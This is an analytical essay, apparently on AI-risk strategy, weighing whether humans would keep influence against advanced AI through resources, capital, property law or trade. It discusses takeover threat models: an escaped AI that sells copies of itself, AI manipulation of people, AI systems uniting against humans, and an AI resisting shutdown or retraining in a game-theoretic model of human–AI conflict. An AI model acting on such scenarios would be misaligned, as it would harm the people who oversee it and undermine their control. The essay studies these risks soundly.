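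Finnveden traces these problems to Taylor's assumption that the prize is fixed. If the prize can shrink, everyone gains from protecting it, but a small group has less reason to help. It can leave disaster prevention to the larger groups and spend its own resources on growing.

Moral scruples can also put people at a disadvantage. Dai suggested that the most efficient way to gain resources might involve running computer processes that suffer, or that an AI might deliberately choose such methods because decent people could not copy them. Christiano was unsure whether the second was possible, but he accepted that strong scruples would probably break the assumption unless the majority agreed to crush anyone who lacked them.

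His most general reply is that a majority can stop a minority instead of copying it. Police, for example, don't need to be better at burglary than burglars. Humans with 99% of resources might therefore end up with even more than 99% of the influence, provided that they notice the danger and act together.

### Fragile people with other things to do

People need air, food and protection from disease, while an AI trying to make paperclips does not. It could gain influence by releasing an engineered disease or ruining the ecosystems that people depend on. Machines also have weaknesses, such as their need for power stations and chip factories, and Christiano leaves open which side is more vulnerable. But an aligned AI instructed to do what a particular person wants also needs that person to stay alive and tell it what they want.

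Christiano suggests that in an extreme case, aligned AI could put people in storage and revive them once the danger had passed. He thinks this would work, but that most people would hate it and that it will almost certainly be unnecessary. Storage would protect people's eventual influence, but they would have no say in anything while in storage and would have to trust the AI to wake them.

People also spend most of what they have on ordinary things like housing, holidays and children. Christiano would measure their influence over the distant future only by the part of their preferences that concerns it. Dai finds this too glib. If people would later wish that they had cared more about the long run, even a one-time loss could deprive them of much of what they value. Christiano says he shares the worry about people who don't understand or care about the distant future. He adds to his list of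 ways to fail that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

### Manipulation

If an AI serves whatever Paul wants, anyone who changes what Paul wants can turn the AI against his present aims. Paul could protect himself by talking to people only under carefully controlled conditions, but few people would accept such a life, and cutting themselves off from one another would be a greater sacrifice than avoiding obvious physical dangers.

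Persuasion may also favour some values over others. Christiano imagines that it might be easier to convince people to "maximize the complexity of the universe" than to convince them of something subtler. People with the easier message could then spread it, a strategy the others would lack. He welcomes some changes of mind, since people learn from good arguments, but he would not trust a conversion produced by a computer that searched every possible argument for one that worked.

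Manipulation is a particular problem for the 99% calculation because an AI could manipulate people without taking any of their resources. People could still own 99% of everything and use all of it for aims that an AI had chosen for them.

### Not knowing what to want

Agents with explicit goals can combine them. Two AI systems with different but precisely defined goals might agree on a compromise and pursue it as a single agent. Human groups that are still deciding what they want can't easily do this, so 99 small human groups might remain rivals while the AI systems formed one efficient bloc.

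Christiano thinks people have reasonable solutions, such as pooling their resources and sharing the proceeds fairly, voting to forbid certain uses, or holding a lottery for control of the whole pool, which would leave each group's expected share unchanged. He admits these work much better among people who trust one another. Dai is less confident that coordination will become easy, even in the long run.

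What people want also changes between generations. A 16th-century noble could do little to secure specific wishes for our century, but if he trusted later generations to be wiser, he only had to avoid wrecking things for them. Christiano thinks he is perhaps ten times less worried about generational change than about other changes in values, because his own values came from many earlier generational changes. He would worry more if genetic engineering or a new mix of technology and culture produced much stranger changes.

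Dai also doubts that people can always gather influence first and decide later. Some choices may have to come early, before anyone has done much more thinking, particularly choices about bargaining with other civilisations. Finnveden replied that most thinking would do no harm. Designing a better cooling system for computers, for example, teaches nobody anything relevant to such a bargain. (Christiano's list also includes the possibility that civilisations like ours exist inside simulations, but he sees no obvious reason why that would break the assumption.)

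### Whether a small rogue AI could simply win

None of these shares would matter if an AI with very few resources could defeat everyone else. In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu and Shulman (2021) consider an AI that escapes from the company that made it. The company might have between 100 and a million times the AI's resources. They compare the AI to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. They estimate that even if the employee's money grew twice as fast as the fund's, it would take 13 years to catch up.

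But the employee also takes the fund's trading methods, which might be worth closer to 10% of the fund than 0.01%. An escaped AI likewise takes its most valuable asset, itself. Xu and Shulman calculate that a system that cost a trillion dollars to train could sell a copy of itself to a rival company for between 50 billion and 1.5 trillion dollars. Their stated assumptions seem to give a maximum of 750 billion, and one reader objected that a second seller could cut profits much further than they allow for. The price is very uncertain, but counting only the AI's money and computers would still badly understate its position.

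Some readers objected to counting resources at all. Donald Hobson argued that a company's money or a country's weapons can remain formally under its control while serving somebody else, and that an AI might direct nuclear weapons wherever it wanted with one well-crafted message. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped to write the scenario *AI 2027*, pointed to Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso, three conquerors from one small region and one generation who each defeated far larger powers. But Cortés's few hundred Spaniards fought alongside many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of the people they were fighting. The alliances partly support Hobson, because a small force can win by turning other people's resources against their owners.

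Coups are a more recent parallel. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized a country when they could keep other forces from intervening. A coup works because soldiers and officials already obey whoever holds the capital. The world has no equivalent center of command, though it would come closer to having one if a few AI systems ran most armies.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes an exercise in Washington, based on *AI 2027*, in which AI experts and former officials faced an AI that had openly gone rogue. Getting every country to unplug its servers took them a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone. This was an informed guess, since nobody could play the superintelligence realistically. The players had also switched off every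 AI that might have fought it, so the exercise did not test the assumption that humans would have equally capable AI on their side.

A commenter on *The bullseye framework* takes the opposing view that a single AI would have to outdo the vast majority of other agents, human and artificial, and that this is extremely unlikely because specialists outperform generalists. Specialisation does help the defenders, but they have to use it in time, and an attacker that needs to succeed at only one thing can specialise too.

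*AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* makes this point with its "single domain theorem": if attackers can win in one domain, and that domain is enough for a takeover, strength in the others doesn't help. This is true almost by definition, but it is hard to find out whether any such domain exists. The essay rates biology as strongly favouring attackers, computer security as moderately favouring them, and physical defence as depending on circumstances, though it admits these estimates are speculative.

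Defenders also have to obey the law. An AI working for a private security company could not legally enter a stranger's computer without permission, even to remove a rogue system, while the rogue could ignore that limit. But the defender could openly hire people, call the police and ask governments for help. Governments could also give it wider powers, though people might reasonably fear an AI with those powers.

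Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that good AI would fail to stop bad AI in many scenarios, partly because people would not trust the good AI enough. He suggests the only workable defences may be extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building bad AI, or using friendly AI that people cannot correct. Humans who chose the second option might save most of the future for human values, but they would have lost control of the future.

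Nobody has shown whether a small rogue AI would win or lose. Its chances depend on whether some weapon lets a weak attacker destroy a strong defender, how soon people notice the attack, and whether capable aligned AI is already running when it begins. The assumption that humans with most of the resources would keep most of the influence is least convincing for an AI that can hide and strike first, because having the same weapon does little for 99 human groups if the AI kills them before they know it is a threat.

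### When a partial failure costs only part of the future

In Christiano's argument, influence is a matter of degree. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares making a mistake with AI to putting half of one's savings into a Ponzi scheme. The invested half is gone for good, but the rest remains. Losing half of humanity's influence would be terrible, but very different from losing all of it.

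The possibility of outright defeat changes the sums. Let r be the chance that unaligned AI destroys or overpowers everyone else. With the earlier handicap, humans can expect:

(1 − r) × 99q ÷ (99q + 1)

If r is 10% and q is 0.1, this comes to about 82%. If r is 50%, humans can expect slightly less than half on average, even when they compete perfectly. In that case, they end up with either nearly everything or nothing.

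How much influence humans keep also depends on how misalignment is spread across AI systems. If one company builds a rogue system while the others have loyal ones, the loyal systems can defend their owners' share. But a hidden flaw in one widely copied model could turn many of the defending systems against their owners at once. And if every system is slightly disloyal, humans have no fully aligned AI to counter the others. Taylor's proof does not imply that AI that is 90% aligned would deliver 90% of what people want.

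Humans must also begin with a large majority of the resources that matter. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah accepted that people who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and were not fighting among themselves would probably keep at least that share. He was less sure how they would reach that position, because in the scenarios that worried him, people failed to solve alignment and deployed AI anyway. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* adds that AI systems no cleverer than humans could still come to outnumber humans and hold more resources. The symmetry argument would then favour the AI systems if they worked together.

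A share can also be hard to keep when AI builds the next generation of AI. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* divides the AI labour used to build new systems into cooperative and uncooperative work. The model gives both kinds an equal ability to reproduce themselves, based partly on Christiano's assumption. But cooperative work sometimes produces uncooperative systems by accident, and detection catches only some of them. Under the central estimates, uncooperative work settles at about 25% of the total, well above the paper's somewhat arbitrary 10% threshold for high risk.

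Either halving the accident rate or making uncooperative systems about 30% less effective at reproducing themselves would bring it to just under 10%. The figures are rough, and the model treats all misbehaviour as if it spread from one generation of AI to the next, which is not true today. Other plausible settings lead to a takeover. In the central case, though, humans lose some control but not all of it, and how much they lose depends on how often well-meaning developers make mistakes and how quickly they correct them.

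## Whether owning capital would preserve human influence

The resources that give humans their head start in Christiano's argument are mostly property, such as land, company shares, factories and computers. Some people think owning this property could be enough to keep humans in charge. In their view, if AI does all the work and humans own everything it works with, humans can live on the returns and still decide what the machines make next.

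The hope that owning capital would preserve human influence rests partly on sound economics. Owners of tools have always had to share the proceeds with workers, because tools produce nothing unless someone uses them. If machines needed no workers, their owners could keep everything. It is less clear that humans would remain the owners, or that owners would still decide what the machines do.

### Why shares of wealth might stop changing

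In an early essay on machine intelligence and capital, Christiano asked why the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had so little predictable effect on the world today. In a simple model, the effect should have been large. Whoever controls resources also controls what they produce, so people who reinvest everything keep pace with the economy while people who spend fall behind. Eventually the most patient people own nearly everything and the shares stop changing. Somebody who then acquired 1% of the world's wealth could expect to keep that share for a very long time.

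Christiano thought the simple model fails mainly because people are the most valuable resource, and nobody can own the next generation. But machines can remain the property of whoever builds them. If machine intelligence pushed wages below what a person needs to live on, people would matter to the economy only as owners, and the model might hold. The distribution of influence would then "crystallize" as it stood shortly after human-level AI arrived. He found this plausible but far from certain, and warned that a good deal of influence might pass to machines with alien values before that happened.

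In *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), the blogger L Rudolf L argues that money would also buy more than it does now. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had much better funding for most of its history, but SpaceX had more exceptional people and got far ahead. If the best engineer were an AI, anyone who could afford enough chips could run a thousand copies. Money would then buy results directly, and people without money would lose their main way of achieving results. In the essay's best case, society would be something like a much richer Norway in which nobody can move up, and people are important because of what a relative did before AI took over the work.

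Scott Alexander's reply, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, gives several reasons to doubt that people's shares of wealth would stay fixed. Voters tolerate billionaires partly because the economy needs them, and might be less tolerant of billionaires who were immortal and no longer worked. Alexander therefore thinks it quite likely that governments would tax large fortunes until wealth evened out. He also suggests checking whether companies instruct their AI systems to obey the company or the government when the two conflict. That instruction could matter more than who owns the company, because owners would have little power if its AI systems obeyed someone else.

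Trammell and Patel, an economist and a podcaster, give the fullest economic version of this argument in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because when the rich built more machines, each machine became less valuable and each worker more valuable, which pushed wages up. Full automation would end this effect. Capital's share of income in rich countries, historically between 20% and 40%, would rise towards 100%, and nearly everything would eventually belong to those who started richest, saved most and took the right amount of risk.

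Even if owning capital preserves human influence, it could do so for very few people. Trammell and Patel report that the wealthiest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares held by households, while the poorer half own 1%.

Wages might not vanish. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* points out that some goods are "human-intrinsic", meaning customers want a person to provide them. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas described an experiment in which buyers offered much more for a unique art print by a person than for one by an AI. When they heard there were 500 copies, they offered a lot less for the human print but no less for the AI one. If people want this human connection in enough goods and services, labour could keep a large share of income. But Patel objected that only humans have such tastes. AI-run firms that build factories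 for one another have no use for a human barista, so human services could flourish and still make up a shrinking share of the economy.

### Five reasons for doubt

These arguments disagree about which humans would end up rich, but they mostly assume that the AI systems own nothing themselves. Beren Millidge, who does not assume this, expects the human share to shrink even if humans enter the transition owning all the capital, growth is peaceful and business carries on as usual.

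He begins with changes in what counts as capital. Before the Industrial Revolution, wealth was mainly farmland. Factories, mines and railways then offered much higher returns, and industrialists who had started with far less overtook the landowners. AI could leave the owners of today's assets behind in the same way. Housing, for example, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but Trammell and Patel note that a cheap house plays no part in producing computers, robots or energy, and that much of a city house's value comes from being near other people.

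Millidge's second reason is that owners can't protect themselves by buying a share of everything new. An index fund buys shares in the companies on a list, but those are established companies, and most growth in an economic revolution comes from firms not yet on the list. Patel suggested that this is one reason the Rockefellers' descendants don't own the world: a small part of the economy of a century ago accounts for most of the value today, and a family that missed it fell behind. Philip Trammell, the economist of the pair, was less worried. Private firms make up well under 20% of the value of sizeable American companies, and he expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to sell shares to the public before long. Anthropic has since filed to do so.

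These two reasons explain why particular owners lose their place. They reduce humanity's total share only if the newcomers are AI systems, because a fortune that passes from a landlord to a human founder still belongs to a human.

The third reason is value leakage, which could turn AI systems into owners. Suppose humans own every data centre and rent computing time to independent AI agents. One agent can earn $100 from an hour of computing and another can earn $60. If the owners charge everyone $60, both agents rent and the first keeps $40, which it can invest. To take that $40, the owners would have to know what each hour was worth to each customer and charge accordingly. Feudal landlords came close to doing this, because they knew roughly what a field would yield and could set the rent to match. They knew much less about what a factory would earn on the same land, so the industrialist kept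 the difference. Humans would know even less about new kinds of business invented by AI systems.

Millidge's fourth reason is that rapid growth makes the leak more serious. When most of the world's wealth is new, whoever captures a small share of the new wealth soon holds a noticeable share of the total, and that share then earns returns too.

Finally, owners have little power over managers. Shareholders can usually stop the worst abuses, but they know far less about the company than its managers do and have less reason to focus on it. The founders' special share in Anthropic, for example, would leave public investors with a claim on its profits but little say in its decisions. Index funds make the problem worse, because owning a sliver of ten thousand firms protects people's wealth as well as possible but leaves them no time to supervise any of those firms. Millidge thinks humans could pass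 the point of no return this way while still owning most of the economy on paper.

One reader objected that this argument assumes AI systems work for themselves. Suppose aristocrats had entered the Industrial Revolution with 90% of the capital, and 90% of the industrialists and workers had been devoted to making them richer. The aristocrats would probably have kept about 90%. Likewise, an AI agent that faithfully serves its owner hands over the $40 and keeps none of it. This seems right, and Millidge's proposed ban on AI populations that can support themselves rests on much the same point. His argument is a good reason to think that capital will not protect humans if alignment fails, but it is much weaker if alignment succeeds. Even then, slightly disloyal managers could drain the owners' influence without owning anything.

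### What happened to the landed aristocracy

Millidge's main historical evidence is that landed aristocrats dominated almost every society before industrialisation, but had little or no influence within 100 to 200 years of its start. They had the capital and the political power when it began, so if owning capital were enough to preserve influence, they should have stayed dominant.

British records only partly support this. In *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (2024), Bond and Morton collected the official valuations of about 3,000 hereditary peers' estates at death. Farmland lost almost two-thirds of its value in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, yet the peers' average wealth, adjusted for inflation, rose. It began to decline only after the First World War, well over a century after industrialisation began. In an earlier article,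 *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), they dated the start of serious decline to the Second World War and found that the wealth of businessmen who had recently received titles masked a fall between the wars.

The average British peer's wealth fell from more than £20 million in today's money early in the twentieth century to about £5 million later on, according to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*. Peers were still rich, and even the typical peer left more than a million pounds in every decade.

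The peers' fortunes fell roughly in step with those of other rich Britons. The richest 1% owned about 70% of the country's wealth at the end of the nineteenth century and less than 20% in the early 1980s. Bond and Morton conclude that aristocrats lost ground mainly because they were rich, rather than because they were aristocrats. The top rate of inheritance tax doubled to 40% after the First World War and later reached 80%. Some of the apparent decline also reflects hidden wealth. *The hidden wealth of English dynasties, 1892–2016*, by Neil Cummins, estimates that the richest 1% have concealed about 35% of their wealth at death since 1920.

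Taxes and other pressures after the wars reduced both the new industrial fortunes and the old landed ones, whereas Millidge's account suggests that the new simply crowded out the old. His comparison works better for political power. Hereditary peers were Britain's ruling class until the early twentieth century, largely through the House of Lords, and in 1911 Parliament took away the Lords' power to block budgets. The peers' wealth had not prevented this, and without the veto they were much less able to protect that wealth when the heaviest inheritance taxes came later. Two wars and a wider electorate also help explain those taxes, so the order of events is only suggestive. Still, it casts doubt on Millidge's relatively hopeful prediction that human political power, at least on Earth, will outlast human economic power.

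British peers may also be an unusually favorable sample. There were only 168 English peers in 1707, whereas nobles made up 7% or 8% of Spain's population in 1768, and most of them had much less wealth to lose. Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues (2019), in *Aristocratic Wealth and Inequality in a Changing Society*, examined more than 200 Swedish nobles' estates for each of four years between 1750 and 1900. Bond and Morton describe these nobles' wealth as modest compared with that of their British counterparts. In France and Russia, revolutionaries took much of what the nobility owned.

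Family advantage nevertheless lasts a long time. Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins traced English families with rare surnames from 1858 to 2012 and found that wealth was correlated even across five generations. They estimated that families keep 70% to 75% of their advantage in each generation, measured on a logarithmic scale. At 75%, a family 100 times as rich as average could expect to be about three times as rich as average five generations later. Descendants of the rich do well for a century or more, but their share of total wealth falls steeply.

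Aristocrats could also adapt in ways that humans facing AI might not. An aristocrat's daughter could marry a factory owner, and his son could join a bank. The new factory owners and bankers wanted laws that secured their own property, and those laws also protected the old families. A human can't become an AI system as easily, and AI systems might not need the same laws.

### How quickly a share could shrink

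Nobody knows the real rate of leakage, so the sums that follow are only illustrations. Suppose humans start with everything, a fraction ℓ of it leaks to AI systems in each round of growth, and nothing comes back. After n rounds humans hold:

human share = (1 − ℓ)ⁿ

If 1% of the human share leaks each round, the share halves in about 69 rounds, and if 50% leaks, humans hold about 0.1% after ten. Millidge suspects that established owners have usually captured less than half of new wealth. That history is a poor guide to the leak rate ℓ, however, because the rest went to other people rather than AIs.

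The length of a round matters as much as the size of the leak. Sixty-nine rounds would take almost 1,400 years if each lasted 20 years, but less than six years if each lasted a month. The formula also assumes that each round creates so much new wealth that the old wealth is negligible. If the economy only doubled in each round, humans would keep all their old wealth and lose 1% of their portion of the new wealth. Their share of the total would then fall by about half a percent per round and take about 138 rounds to halve.

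Some wealth would probably flow back. If taxes or dividends return a fraction r of the AI systems' share to humans in each round, the human share falls only until the two flows balance:

long-run human share = r ÷ (ℓ + r)

If humans lose 10% of their share to AI in each period and get back 1% of AI's share, they end up with about 9% of the total. They would keep half only if the two rates were equal. Even a small, dependable return keeps their share above zero, so the long-run result depends heavily on whether people can go on collecting it.

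Trammell and Patel give a reason to think a tax on capital would be hard to collect. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one raises its taxes, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, it takes around a decade before the investor has twice as much capital in the second country as in the first. If capital earns 100% a year, it takes less than one year. Robot factories could also move to places with no skilled workers, out to sea or into space. A tax on capital would therefore need wide international agreement, and a country that stayed out might soon outgrow all those that joined.

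Humans could also lose their lead without any leakage, simply by spending. Suppose they own 99 times as much as AI systems do and both earn the same return, but humans steadily consume 3% of their wealth a year while the AI systems reinvest everything. The two sides are equal after:

ln(99) ÷ 0.03 ≈ 153 years

After another 153 years, the AI systems are ahead by 99 to 1. The rate of return doesn't affect this result because it is the same for both, but the spending rate matters a great deal. Very rich people don't need to spend 3% a year. If humans spent 0.1%, their lead would last about 4,600 years.

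In the interview with Patel, Trammell argued that whoever never tires of accumulating wealth will save the most and eventually own most of it. That could be an AI or a human who wants to colonise galaxies. A few insatiable billionaires might therefore keep the human share of wealth high for a very long time, though this would do little for other people's influence.

### Who would enforce the deeds

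All these calculations assume that people keep what they own until they spend it, sell it or pay it in tax. But property rights are only useful if others respect them or are made to. Today courts, police and, in the last resort, soldiers enforce them. If AI systems did those jobs better than people, human owners would have to rely on those systems to protect their property from AI.

Mowshowitz argues in *Dos Capital* (2026) that Trammell and Patel leave their most doubtful assumptions unstated: that humans will remain the main owners, will invest sensibly among much more capable minds, and will have their claims respected forever, even claims to whole galaxies. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares such claims to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea.

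AI systems might have a use for property law. If they traded with one another, they would need some way to settle who owned what, and taking property from humans could make every other owner worry about losing theirs. But Mowshowitz points out that societies have often confiscated the wealth of groups that had money but little power while protecting everyone else's. AI systems might likewise respect one another's property and take ours.

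AI systems might not need to break the law to take their owners' wealth. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* describes a hypothetical case in which some French nobles made the kingdom's laws so complicated, and its finances so full of loopholes, that the other nobles lost their wealth by due process. Owners today can hire lawyers about as clever as the other side's, but an owner facing contracts that AI systems drafted would need an equally good AI lawyer, and would have to trust it without being able to check its work.

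Trammell and Patel think citizens might keep real power even when nobody needs their labour. They write that power can come from being necessary for production or from being "sufficient for destruction", and that technology may spread the second kind widely. They hope people could keep enough of it to demand a say, but not enough to devastate the world. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, replied that an engineered disease threatens people much more than a state that runs on machines. He added that if the threat did work, governments would have a reason to want fewer free people. Both objections are strong, and the second suggests that this kind of power could leave people less safe than they would be without it.

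If the AI systems that serve as police, judges and lawyers are reliably loyal, human property is probably secure. But humans would then owe their position to that loyalty rather than to their property. Ownership could not make a disloyal system obey, though it could still settle which humans the loyal systems worked for, which matters a great deal to those humans.

### Growing richer with a smaller share

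People can get richer even as their share of wealth shrinks. In the spending example, suppose all capital earns 10% a year, so that AI wealth grows by 10% and human wealth by 7%. When AI wealth catches up with human wealth after 153 years, humans are about 45,000 times as rich as at the start. Most people might not notice anything wrong, since every generation would be far better off than its parents.

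In such an economy, even modest gifts from the rich could make other people much wealthier. L Rudolf L calculates in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to foreigners, their fortunes would have to double 16 times before the gift came to $500,000 for every person on Earth. At 3% growth a year, that would take nearly four centuries. If the economy doubled every few months, it would take a few years.

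Millidge similarly thinks almost everyone might live in great abundance while the human share of the economy shrinks towards zero, which could take many decades or even centuries. Mowshowitz would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth, and an end to ageing, in a world where other people owned galaxies, as long as the politics were stable enough for him to enjoy it in peace.

That condition is hard to meet for people who live on payments from a government that doesn't need them. Imas therefore told Patel that he thought "universal basic capital", which would give each person their own shares, would be more secure than a universal basic income. Choosing the shares is difficult because today's leading AI company could become worthless while an obscure robotics firm took over its business. A broad fund would reduce that risk. Trammell suggested that governments could raise the money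 with a general tax and hand out the shares, but they would have to do so while voters could still make them.

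## Whether powerful AIs would trade with humans or spare them

Owning shares protects people only if whoever holds power has a reason to honour that ownership. AI systems that held power and did not share human goals might still leave people alive if people were useful, if fighting them would take many resources, if sparing them would take few, or if rival AI systems kept one another in check. The survivors might live comfortably or miserably, and might have no influence either way.

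### Comparative advantage

The hope of trade usually rests on comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's principle that both sides can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Suppose an AI system and a person can each produce designs and repairs:

| | Designs per hour | Repairs per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 10 |
| Human | 1 | 1 |

The AI gives up 10 designs for every repair it makes, while the person gives up only one. If they trade 5 designs for each repair, the AI gives up 5 designs per repair instead of 10, and the person gets 5 designs for an hour's work instead of one.

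The economist Noah Smith has used this principle to argue that people could keep well-paid jobs alongside superhuman AI. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) develops the argument with an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. Computing time it spends maintaining its own servers is time it can't spend finding primes, so it might hire people to do the maintenance and pay them with, say, the formula for a vaccine.

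But a person's wage also has to cover what that person needs to live. In the example, the AI will never pay more than 10 designs for a repair, because it gives up only 10 designs when it does the repair itself. A person who makes 8 repairs a day can earn at most 80 designs. Suppose the land and energy that keep this person alive for a day could run the AI for one more hour. The AI could make 100 designs with them, so it would outbid the person for the land and energy, even though both sides gain from every repair they trade.

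Improving the AI's design skills wouldn't help the person. If the AI could make 1,000 designs an hour, it would trade up to 800 designs for the day's repairs, but the land and energy would now be worth 1,000 designs. The AI could make 10 repairs with that land and energy, so the person can earn a living only by making more than 10. More generally, people can earn a living only if they can do something better than AI could with the resources they live on.

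Salib and Goldstein accept that whether an AI would trade with humans depends on which resource limits it. If energy is the limit, they expect the AI to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". If chips are the limit, the AI can pay people in energy, because nobody needs a chip to stay alive. They add that a very capable AI might end the energy shortage by building fusion reactors. Trade could work for a while, but chip factories also need energy, metals and land, so an AI with time to build more factories would eventually have a use for the resources people need to live.

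Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point with horses. Ricardo's arithmetic assumes that both traders continue to exist, but horses went to glue factories after cars arrived because their work was no longer always worth the cost of their hay. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, warns that economic models depend on simplifying assumptions that may fail in a world full of AI.

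People who own land could live on it without selling their labour. *On comparative advantage and AGI* therefore asks how people who own no capital would survive if AI outcompeted their labour. Landowners would be safe only while nobody took their land. *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that the theorem of comparative advantage shows trading is at least as good as leaving each other alone, but doesn't rule out that the stronger party could do even better by killing the weaker one and taking its property. The essay also rejects as "wildly mistaken" the idea that Europeans hardly traded with Native Americans. If they did trade substantially, the history gives humans even less reason to rely on trade for protection, since Europeans took the land anyway.

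Comparative advantage could therefore make people comfortable, even rich, as long as AI systems needed their work and could not profitably rob them. If either condition failed, it would offer little security. Even while both held, workers whom employers could cheaply replace would have little influence.

### Why people do not trade with ants

Katja Grace (2023), an AI researcher, disputes the common argument that AIs wouldn't trade with humans because humans don't trade with ants. She thinks ants could do useful work for people, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, driving pests off crops and looking for leaks inside walls. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, so she guesses that $5 would be a fair daily wage for them. She estimates that a colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for that amount,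 while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

People can't force ants to do this work. They also can't trade for it, because they have no way to tell ants what they want or that they would give something in return. AI systems can already talk to people, so this obstacle would not prevent them from trading with humans.

One objection is that the main obstacle to trading with ants is their minds. They may be unable to remember an agreement or adapt to a new task, and people might be equally unable to follow what an advanced AI wanted from them. Grace replies that useful trades need few shared ideas. If ants could understand "go over there and we won't kill you", both sides would be better off. That is true, but it is a poor bargain for the ants, who lose the house and keep only their lives. *Comparative advantage and AI* describes an extreme case in which the stronger side offers a painless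 death to anyone who doesn't fight back.

Ants can also squeeze into cracks that no human hand can reach, whereas AI systems with good robots might eventually do everything people can do. Grace concedes that humans could at some point be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to humans. Her argument is still a good reason not to assume that the weak are useless, and people might keep odd jobs for a long time after losing power. But even the well-paid ants in her example would get only sugar, and they would have no say in how humans run things.

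### A bargain in law

People have more to bargain with while they still own the computers and can switch AI systems off. Salib and Goldstein would use that time to give AI systems the right to hold property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can now. Their proposal concerns moderately powerful AI, which could seriously fight humanity without being sure of winning.

They begin with what they expect to happen under present law. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, so it has a reason to shut down or retrain the first system. If the AI foresees this, it has a reason to resist, and the police and the army would side with the company. Salib and Goldstein treat the conflict as a game in which humans and AI each choose whether to attack, meaning to disable the other permanently, or to ignore the other:

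| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore AI | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The numbers are illustrative, but their order matters. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side does not. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

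Threatening to punish the AI would not deter it, because it already expects people to shut it down. A promise not to attack would not help either, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AI systems a right not to be deleted while still making them work for humans. With the payoffs above, people could give an obedient AI 1,500 and keep 3,500, which both sides would prefer to fighting. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people could not give the AI the 1,000 it would want for obeying and still keep the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. People would also have to give something up every day to honor the right, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it eventually.

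Ordinary contracts avoid these problems because both sides gain from them and each contract is small enough for a court to enforce. An AI might sell a vaccine for some computing time, then make a similar trade the next week. In the model, every exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, more than it would have gained from a successful attack. Each side would still attack if it expected the other to, so peace also requires trust. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while humans could still take all the profit from AI by force, because giving up that profit would be good evidence that humans meant to keep the peace.

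The model leaves out the chance that trade will end. Salib and Goldstein say that valuing future gains less would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but this is true only up to a point. If each exchange has a 0.1% chance of being the last, the gains each side can expect come to

3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000

and attacking at the start is more profitable. At these payoffs, peace wins only if the chance is below 0.06%. Bigger gains from each exchange would solve this problem, but they would not solve another one. The model gives a successful attacker 5,000 and then stops counting, although an AI that had seized all the world's computers could go on finding primes with them indefinitely. The AI has to compare a future of trading with people against a future of using everything they own, so the argument still depends on whether human work is worth more than human resources.

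Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. However, in neither case could one side do all the other's work itself at lower cost. Their article also gives a less encouraging example. The Portuguese Inquisition singled out wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and took their assets, even though this damaged the country's trade.

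It might help more if AI systems depended on humans. Suppose they relied so heavily on human repair crews and power stations that their payoff would be 4,000 from peace, 3,000 from conquest, 500 from a war, and nothing from a human attack they didn't answer. They would then do better by keeping the peace as long as they thought the chance of a human attack was below two-thirds. But this protection would weaken as robots learned to do the repairs.

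### When the leverage runs out

War destroys things both sides want, which gives even the stronger side a reason to compromise. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could therefore expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, and would prefer any settlement that gave it more.

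Suppose that the AI's chance of winning is p and that war would destroy a fraction d of everything. An AI that cares only about its expected share will settle for anything above p(1 − d), so the most that people could get by bargaining is:

human share = 1 − p(1 − d)

If each side is equally likely to win a war that would destroy 20%, people can get at most 60%. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 95%, that falls to 24%. If the AI has a 99.9% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, people can get at most 1.1%, and the AI has a strong incentive to offer less.

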